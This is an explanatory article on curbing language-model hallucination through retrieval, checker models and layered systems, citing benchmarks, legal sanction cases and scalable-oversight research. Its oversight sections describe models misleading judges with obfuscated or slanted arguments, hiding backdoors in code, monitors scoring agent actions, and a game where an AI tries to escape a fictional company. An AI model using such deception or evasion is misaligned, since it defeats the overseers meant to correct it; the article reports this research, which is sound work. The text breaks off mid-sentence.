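| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by about 16 points. Most of Claude's improvement came from research and medicine. The rate rose for Claude's programming answers and GPT-5.2's legal answers, but by too little to prove that search did harm. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on the same legal questions was 28.8 percent at low reasoning effort, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high, so swings of several points are normal. Even with search, about a third of each model's legal claims failed the test, though the test was strict and some of those failures would be a wrong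 page number or a slightly overstated holding.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also published separate failure rates for the reference and the content. With search, Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent and its content failures from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. The categories overlap, since the two rates without search sum to more than 100 percent, and the content rate nearly equals the overall hallucination rate. The last column of the next table is the overall rate minus the reference failure rate, which gives the share of claims that cite a correct reference that does not support them.

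| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 83.9 → 29.5 | 45.4 → 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 51.6 | 47.2 → 46.2 |

Search cut failed references by about four fifths for both models. It halved Claude's unsupported claims about real sources but barely changed GPT-5.2's. Search therefore reduces invented papers more reliably than it reduces misdescriptions of real ones.

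Part of the difference between the two models may come from the sources they used. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to open. If a model sees only a paper's title and abstract, anything it says about the rest is a guess. Better tools for reading documents might prevent some of these errors without changing the model.

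Hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn in the three domains that required citations. Without search, models repeated between 3 and 20 percent of their incorrect first-turn references in later turns. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references. Earlier answers stay in the prompt, so an invented source can influence the next answer much as a retrieved passage would.

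### Whether newer models still need search

The models in *HalluHard* came out between August and December 2025. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores suggests that later models can recall more facts, and looking up an answer adds little when a model can already recall it. But even the most accurate model on that benchmark misses about a third of the questions, and a model's training data can't include a ruling issued after training ended.

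Newer models may also search better. FACTS, a benchmark suite from Google DeepMind (2025), tests answering from memory and answering with search separately. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35 percent in the memory part and by 55 percent in the search part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 percent from memory and 73.2 percent with search, and GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7 percent, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two parts use different questions, so the gaps between these scores do not measure the effect of search. Hacks/Hackers also points out that Google built the benchmark and has the top score on it, although a private set of questions makes it harder to train on the test.

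Given these results, search probably still helps the models of 2026. The benefit should be shrinking for well-documented facts, as newer models answer more questions about them correctly without search, but remain large for recent or obscure facts.

### When the search finds nothing or too little

When the retrieved documents lack the answer, the model should say so. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tests this with 204 questions about figures that a long document does not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 percent. The best models have nearly solved this form of the problem, but the test does not cover documents that partly answer the question.

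Passages that come close to the answer are more misleading. The lawyer's search might return a ruling on late rent for a shop when her client rents a flat, or a passage that breaks off just before the court's conclusion. Both are highly relevant, but neither answers her question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) separates relevance from sufficiency, and defines a context as sufficient if the answer can be inferred from it. A language model labels each set of documents as sufficient or insufficient, and a separate step grades each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

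Labeling both whether the documents were sufficient and whether the answer was correct shows where a failure occurred. A wrong answer from sufficient documents is a reading error, which a better search would not have prevented. If the answer is wrong and the documents were insufficient, the search failed first, and the model then failed to abstain. If the answer is correct although the documents were insufficient, the model must have used its memory or guessed. An ordinary accuracy score counts this answer as a success, but a lawyer who checks its citation will not find the support she needs.

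An experiment in *HalluHard* suggests why partial evidence is risky. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to guess when their training text contained a little information about an item. The experiment tested memory, but a nearly relevant passage could lead a model to guess in the same way.

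### When sources conflict, mislead or get misread

A search can also return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which this happens. On the hardest set, strong models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, answered almost no questions correctly. The researchers chose these questions for their difficulty, so the result shows how badly search can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

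Counting sources does not resolve such conflicts. If ten websites copied a mistake from one article, a search returns ten passages that agree, and a model that follows the majority will give a false answer that is faithful to the ten sources it cites.

An authentic legal source can be out of date. For example, a ruling on late rent stays in the database after a higher court overturns it, and its text doesn't include the reversal. Hicks reports a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The models could search CourtListener in part of that test. To catch overturned rulings, law firms subscribe to commercial citators, which track how later courts have treated a decision. Free Law Project is building a free one.

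Hallucinations can also enter the documents a system retrieves. Judges who sanction a lawyer for inventing a case often name the case in their opinion, which then goes into legal databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these invented cases. A retrieval system that splits opinions into passages may retrieve the invented citation without the finding that it is fake, because the two can be in different passages.

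Finally, the search may find the right document but the model may misread it. It can present a court's summary of the landlord's argument as the court's own view, or drop the condition that the landlord knew of the breach when he accepted the money. Researchers can study this failure separately by giving the model the document directly. Since 2023, Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a leaderboard that tests models this way. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company, dissatisfied with existing hallucination detectors, gave a judge model human-labeled examples of hallucinations. Vectara's newer leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data. A good score shows that a model stays close to its documents, whatever their quality.

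### Grounded products in use

Sellers of legal research software have connected their tools to large collections of real decisions, which should make invented cases rare. Varun Magesh and colleagues audited leading tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and still found hallucination rates between 17 and 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library. The upper end is close to the result in *HalluHard*, where a third of legal claims failed with search, though the two studies used different questions and standards. Vendors have had time to improve their products since the audit.

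General search engines reach far more people. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the search results, had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025. Oumi, an AI company, audited them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Such audits can quickly become outdated because the company can replace the underlying model at any time. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that the scale worried him more than the accuracy rate. If each of two billion users saw one overview in a month and 1 percent of the overviews were wrong, 20 million answers would be wrong.

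Court decisions offer a different kind of evidence, because judges sometimes rule on whether a citation is real. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such decisions since April 2025 in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

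The true number is higher because many fabrications go unnoticed, judges do not mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online, according to Reason's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026). Most of the recorded cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. These users mostly relied on mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT. Specialized legal tools seem more reliable, though not error-free, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

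Quarterly case counts have fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. A decline would be impressive because more lawyers now use AI. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

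The decline is less certain than it looks, because cases enter the database late. The four quarterly figures sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. More recently, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, and gained 150 in the following six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those additions are older. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow, and the third quarter's may end up no lower than the second's. Even a real decline might have causes other than better technology, such as lawyers checking their citations after reading about the sanctions.

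### False authority and findable errors

A serious objection to grounding is that citations make false claims look researched. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief in an Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits. The judge called 12 of its 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of them did not exist, but carried case numbers and the initials of real judges. A reader would probably have been more suspicious of the same arguments without citations. Retrieval could make the problem worse, because a link that opens a real court decision is more convincing than a dead one.

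Defenders of grounding can reply that a false claim with a source is easier to expose than one without. The Arizona judge could establish that the three cases did not exist because the brief named them. If the brief had only said that courts generally favour the claimant, there would have been no citations to look up. Free Law Project's lookup tool automates the search for cited cases by comparing citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flagging those it cannot find.

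The strength of this reply depends on the kind of error. Hicks matches each type of legal mistake to the check that can catch it. A lookup catches an invented case, but only a careful reading shows that a real case doesn't support the point, and it takes a citator to find out that a court has overturned it. Citation checks don't help with a weak argument, and catching one requires a lawyer who knows the client.

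Grounding shifts errors from failed references towards unsupported claims about real sources. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, failed references made up 46 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinations without search and 24 percent with it. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 37 to 12 percent. A reader who only checks that each source exists would therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors. With search, Claude's unsupported claims about real sources still fell from 45 to 23 in every hundred. GPT-5.2's rate stayed at about 46, although nearly all of its citations now passed a lookup.

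Someone also has to check for the errors. In a Louisiana personal injury case in 2026, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven more quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times. The lawyer could have found all of these errors by checking, as the clerk had done with the first draft. In Charlotin's data, lack of time appears to be a common reason why lawyers skip this step. Comparing every cited decision with the brief is slow, but another model can at least attempt it, as the judge model in *HalluHard* does.

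## Have other models check the output

A lawyer can compare her own brief with every decision it cites, but nobody can do this for all the answers that chatbots write. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each checked 48 answers by GPT-4, researching each answer online for about 20 minutes and earning at least $17.50 per answer. At that rate, checking a million answers would take more than 300,000 hours and cost at least $17.5 million. Even so, the freelancers were right only about 74 percent of the time. A model can read an answer and its sources much faster.

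Developers face the same shortage when they train a model by reinforcement learning, because the algorithm needs a score for every sampled answer. A program can score code by running tests, but people or other models must score legal advice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that developers usually collect human labels in advance. As training changes the model, those labels fit its answers less and less.

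A fast checker would not help if it had to be as capable as the generator, because it might then be no more trustworthy. Oversight research is mainly about strong models that may mislead their overseers. Researchers hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so that a weaker but trusted model, or a person with some help, can supervise a stronger model.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

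For many tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. Finding a ruling on late rent among millions of decisions is hard, but reading the one the model found takes a few minutes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule. Building one without conflicts is difficult, but an organizer can check any single requirement by comparing a few entries. If there are J requirements and she checks one at random, she has at least a 1/J chance of catching a faulty schedule, however persuasive the model's output is.

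Some claims offer no such shortcut. If a model states that no court has ever ruled the other way, the checker has no document to read and must repeat the search. Subtle errors are also hard to catch. *Confirmation bias* cites work by Sinha and colleagues, who report that models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs even for problems they can solve themselves.

A checker's own mistakes also add up over many small checks. Suppose each check has a 5 percent chance of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer rejects a claim after one failed check. A false claim then has a 0.95⁶⁰ chance of surviving 60 checks, or about 5 percent. But if the reviewer also wrongly fails a true claim in 1 percent of checks, a true claim has only a 0.99⁶⁰ chance of surviving all 60, or about 55 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive the right length for a review from the reliability of each check, which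 depends on the reviewer's effort and expertise.

Elasky and colleagues compared how well models judge solutions with how well they produce them. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of programming and logic problems were right 76 to 91 percent of the time when they judged whether a given solution was correct. The advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because a judge that approved everything would be right whenever the solution was, or about 60 to 74 percent of the time.

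### From a single judge to a debate

The simplest checker is a single model acting as a judge. It receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, then generates a verdict or a score, often after some reasoning. A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agree with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, but that they also favour answers based on their position in the prompt, their length or whether the judge wrote them. Agreement with people is also a limited measure of accuracy, because people can miss an invented precedent too.

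A critic looks for flaws before the judge decides. It might write that the cited decision concerns a shop, but the client rents a flat. The judge can then check a specific objection instead of a whole answer. Model-written critiques have helped people find errors in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues (2022) also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticize.

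In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. Researchers often assign the consultant a side so that it defends the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and take turns attacking each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the code's author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's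 manual, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

This narrowing gives debate its theoretical appeal. If an argument rests on ten claims, each of these on ten others, and each of those on ten more, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. A debate that follows one disputed claim at each level leaves the judge only one of the 1,000 to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

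Monitors check a model while it works. A program records the model's written reasoning and its actions, such as the commands it runs, and the monitor gives each step a suspicion score. The program blocks steps that score above a threshold or sends them to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful steps but raises more false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. Reading the reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that written reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer.

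### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge evaluate a stronger model's answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids. The stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic based on the same model then agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. They compared debate with open consultancy, which uses the same procedure without the critic.

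Accuracy would flatter a judge that approves almost everything, so the researchers used macro-F1. For each of the two labels, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right with the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution is 74 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved alone and the change in macro-F1, in points, when a critic took part.

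| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solved alone by stronger model | Solved alone by judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

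The two small changes could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters in training because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

All five strong models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, so this advantage does not explain why debate failed in two cases. Debate also needed a critic that was better than the judge working alone. In the two failed pairs, the critic was not better, and the judges used it badly. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16 to 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarized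 what the two sides had said.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed few verdicts, and replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems. One independent critique therefore seems able to replace a full debate with less compute, at least for labelling answers to problems of this kind.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have obtained almost the same labels by asking the critic alone. A separate judge would be more useful if the critic might lie, but the experiment did not test this, because critics were free to take whichever side they believed. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. This measurement requires answers already known to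 be right or wrong, which are hardest to get for the tasks that most need oversight.

### Human judges and their prior beliefs

People often already have an opinion on the claims they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge 121 claims about the disease, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence rating. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, or one copy argued for an assigned side. Both methods included references and let the participant ask questions. The study ran 448 sessions of each.

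| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1% | 61.4 → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1% | 63.4 → 55.9% |
| Skeptics | 62.0 → 69.0% | 59.3 → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was large for participants with mainstream views but could have been due to chance for skeptics. Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, so people scored worse after consultancy than if they had always reported 50 percent confidence, which would score 0.25.

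The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. The published session counts imply that participants were right in about 84 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the correct answer and in 37 percent when it argued for a wrong one. If the consultant had been right more than about 70 percent of the time, and equally persuasive, consultancy would have matched or beaten debate. Most people use a chatbot because they expect it to be right more than half the time.

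*Confirmation bias* tests this more realistic case, with models that were right three times out of four. In its first experiment, 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent after they talked to a model, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting its answer every time. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is close to a one-round debate. This did not significantly raise overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong. Earlier experiments with weak models as judges had also found that debate helped when the stronger model was wrong, but in those experiments it lowered accuracy when the stronger model was right.

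In the second experiment, the 106 freelancers knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, since freelancers with it scored 73 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they took support for any part of its argument as support for the conclusion. Ten other people who worked without AI also averaged 73 percent, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers. Because this group was so small, the result is only weak evidence that AI advice does harm, but it shows that some people could have found the errors.

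In an earlier, more promising experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that participants answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. This strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, so it should help less as models learn more.

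Newer work gives debate mixed support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, so that prior knowledge does not count as a benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two advisers work together, instead of competing, to find the simpler claim on which they disagree. This method is meant to rely less on the judge's skill, and it improved judge accuracy by 12.9 percent on average.

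Debate has also done better when the debaters can quote from a text the judge cannot see, but in that setup they give the judge evidence as well as criticism.

### Overseeing a much stronger model

If oversight is to work for future models, its success must not collapse as the overseen model gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a model that tries to defeat it, called Houdini. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

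p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the scores are equal, and a 9 percent chance when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers then compared each model's skill in a game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In the debate game, the Guard is the judge and has to pick the right side. The next two games come closest to monitoring. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome.

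More capable judges did better in debate, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing because each faced an equally strong opponent. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than it helped inspectors. More capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but their backdoors were not more deceptive.

The researchers also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. All four fall further as the gap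 grows.

Debate is less of an exception than it appears from these numbers. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7 percent is hardly better than guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The low figures for those games are also somewhat uncertain because they are extrapolated from fitted lines. In the rounds of Backdoor Code that Engels and colleagues actually ran, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest inspectors.

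*Confirmation bias* points out that the questions stayed equally hard while the judges improved, so the favourable trend in debate may also have appeared simply because stronger judges knew more answers. A better test would make the questions harder as the debaters improve.

### Deceptive models and questions with known answers

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so they mostly test oversight on factual claims, reading comprehension, exam questions, code and puzzles. Engels and colleagues' main debate experiment used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Results from these tests are directly relevant to hallucination, perhaps more than to the problem that motivates the research.

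Deception in these experiments is also mild. In the COVID-19 study, researchers assigned one debater the false side. GPT-4's errors in *Confirmation bias* were ordinary mistakes, and Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive. They note that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test, but they could not retrain many of the models they studied. Their debaters also always opposed each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

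Some ways of catching honest mistakes may fail against a skilled deceiver. In the first experiment of *Confirmation bias*, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations even though the model was wrong at first. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions, combined information from several replies, or both. A deceptive model could keep its story consistent, and one that reasons about its grader could tailor the story to the grader's weaknesses.

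### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Theoretical work can consider more skilled deceivers than those in current experiments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness they found when people debated before human judges. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without revealing where it is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step is wrong.

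Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100. The judge cannot reject every such argument, because a correct argument with 100 difficult steps looks the same. Debate is efficient because it narrows the dispute to a single step, but this depends on someone knowing which step is false.

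One earlier remedy requires debaters to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge every part, which gives up much of debate's efficiency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover cannot find one that is wrong, the estimator wins.

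In the example, the estimator can assign each step a 99 percent chance of being true. If errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. This shifts the burden of finding the flaw from the honest critic to the prover. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and it doesn't know where the error is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

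The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change whether the conclusion holds. A sound legal argument that depends on 100 delicate readings of earlier cases might fail this requirement. The researchers accept this because the method cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They also corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The proof is still about idealized players, and nobody knows how often useful arguments are stable.

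### Correct verdicts and slanted transcripts

Even if the right side always won, the judge might form a false impression of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe wins, but chooses, from many true arguments, those that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge gets the safety question right but may also leave with a belief about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

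Their mathematical model uses a debate about a long computation. At each step, one side reports the probability of the next result. The opponent can object to a report that is clearly wrong, but must allow small differences because both sides estimate from samples. The reporting side can therefore shift every report by a small amount Δ, upwards if some hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d measures how sensitive the computation is to errors, that side's chance of winning hardly changes. But over T steps, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of what the judge did not know.

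The theorem shows that a transcript can carry extra information, but not that a judge would notice it or draw a false conclusion, so it supports less than the bridge example suggests. The effect per step is also tiny. In this protocol d is at least 150, so Δ must stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million steps. A debate of three speeches is far shorter. The informal point that selection can mislead doesn't need the theorem, since accurate but one-sided legal briefs already illustrate it.

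Holland and colleagues also propose a partial defence, in which the opponent can object to the average error over the last W steps as well as to a single report. This exposes persistent shifts of about 1/(d√W), so making the window four times as long lets the opponent expose shifts half as large, but it gives the judge more work. The defence works because the model's reports are numbers that can be compared with a correct value. A choice among true quotations has no such value, and to detect a slant there, a judge would have to know what the debater left out.

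## Join the three in one layered system

A debate judge who can search the documents is more likely to notice what a debater left out. Advocates of layered systems apply the same reasoning to all three lines of research. They expect every safeguard to fail on some answers, so they add others to catch those failures.

### Gaps that another safeguard can close

Abstaining keeps a model from giving false answers but doesn't help it find the correct ones. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal citations, tested models with an instruction not to guess when they were unsure of a citation. With the instruction, Qwen3-14B's rate of wrong citations fell from 89.8 to 69.9 percent, and it abstained on 30.1 percent of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 100 to 62.7 percent, and it abstained on 37.3 percent. For each model, the rates of wrong citations and abstentions under the instruction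 add up to 100 percent, so practically every citation it still gave was wrong.

Retrieval can supply a real precedent, but the generator may misread it, so a checker has to compare the answer with the source. If the checker finds no support, the system needs a way to decline to answer. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for questions about tax documents that combines mandatory citations with abstention, and calls the pair "a layered defense against unsupported outputs". The system abstained mostly when the retrieved passages were not very similar to the question.

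Checkers also miss some errors. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), models that checked legal claims against a given text averaged 96 percent accuracy on claims that reversed the source's logic, but only 72 percent on phantom citations. A citation lookup like Free Law Project's can catch many phantom citations.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) at the software vendor FlowX.AI make the broadest version of this argument in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, which describes a six-layer design called HALO. They think companies should build systems that keep hallucinations from reaching users unnoticed, rather than wait for a model that never hallucinates. Safety engineers likewise assume that parts will fail and design the whole system to contain the failure. A single judge that catches 95 percent of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty of them, and it may accept the same falsehoods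 as the generator.

HALO's first layer has the model answer from approved documents, and its second restricts the model to a fixed workflow with limits on tool use. The third checks the output, and the fourth abstains if the evidence is too weak. The last two record every step and monitor quality over time. The central claim is that "the escape rate is the product of the layers' individual misses", where the escape rate is the share of hallucinations that reach the user. If so, several mediocre layers could make a very good system. But the claim requires the layers to fail independently, and it can cover only layers that can stop an answer. The last two cannot, since one keeps an audit log and the other looks for trends over weeks.

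### The lawyer's question in a full system

Suppose the lawyer asks whether a landlord who accepted the March rent on 9 March can still evict her client for paying late. Published designs order and combine the steps differently, but a full system could handle her question as follows.

The system first decides whether to search. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) used a small, one-billion-parameter model for this decision, because its system answered questions about photos from smart glasses and had only ten seconds per reply. A legal question clearly needs a search, so the system turns it into a query, ranks the passages it finds and drops those below a minimum score. If none remain, it can stop and report that it found nothing.

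The generator then answers from the passages. It might write that a landlord who accepts rent knowing it is late cannot evict the tenant for that delay, cite a 2011 appeals court ruling, and conclude that the client is safe because her landlord accepted the money on 9 March.

Next, a model splits the answer into claims that a checker can test one at a time: the ruling exists, an appeals court issued it in 2011, it contains this rule, and the landlord accepted the rent on 9 March. The last claim comes from the lawyer's own message, so no library can confirm it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) addresses the same problem with facts about individual patients. Its system labels such claims so that the checker does not reject them for being absent from the guidelines.

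Splitting an answer into claims can also miss its unstated assumptions. The answer depends on the 2011 ruling still being valid and on the landlord having known that the rent was late, but it states neither. A checker that tests only the stated claims would approve the answer even if the ruling had been overturned. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) instead have a model list the conditions that a conclusion requires and mark the critical ones. For the lawyer's question, that list could include whether the ruling is still valid.

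The system then checks each condition. A program can look up the citation and search the ruling for quoted words, while a model judges whether the ruling supports the stated rule. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that public legal databases often lack the official page numbers, so even the lookup has limits. The system marks each condition as supported, contradicted or missing evidence.

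The system needs a rule to turn these results into a decision. For scientific claims, Abdaljalil and colleagues reject the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, accept it if the evidence supports all of them, and otherwise report that there is too little information. For yes-or-no questions, they use a looser rule and answer "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none. With this rule, the lawyer could get a confident "yes" even if nothing confirmed that the ruling still stands.

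Their confidence score would not prevent this. Each condition c has a margin m(c), its score for support minus its score for contradiction, and the overall confidence is

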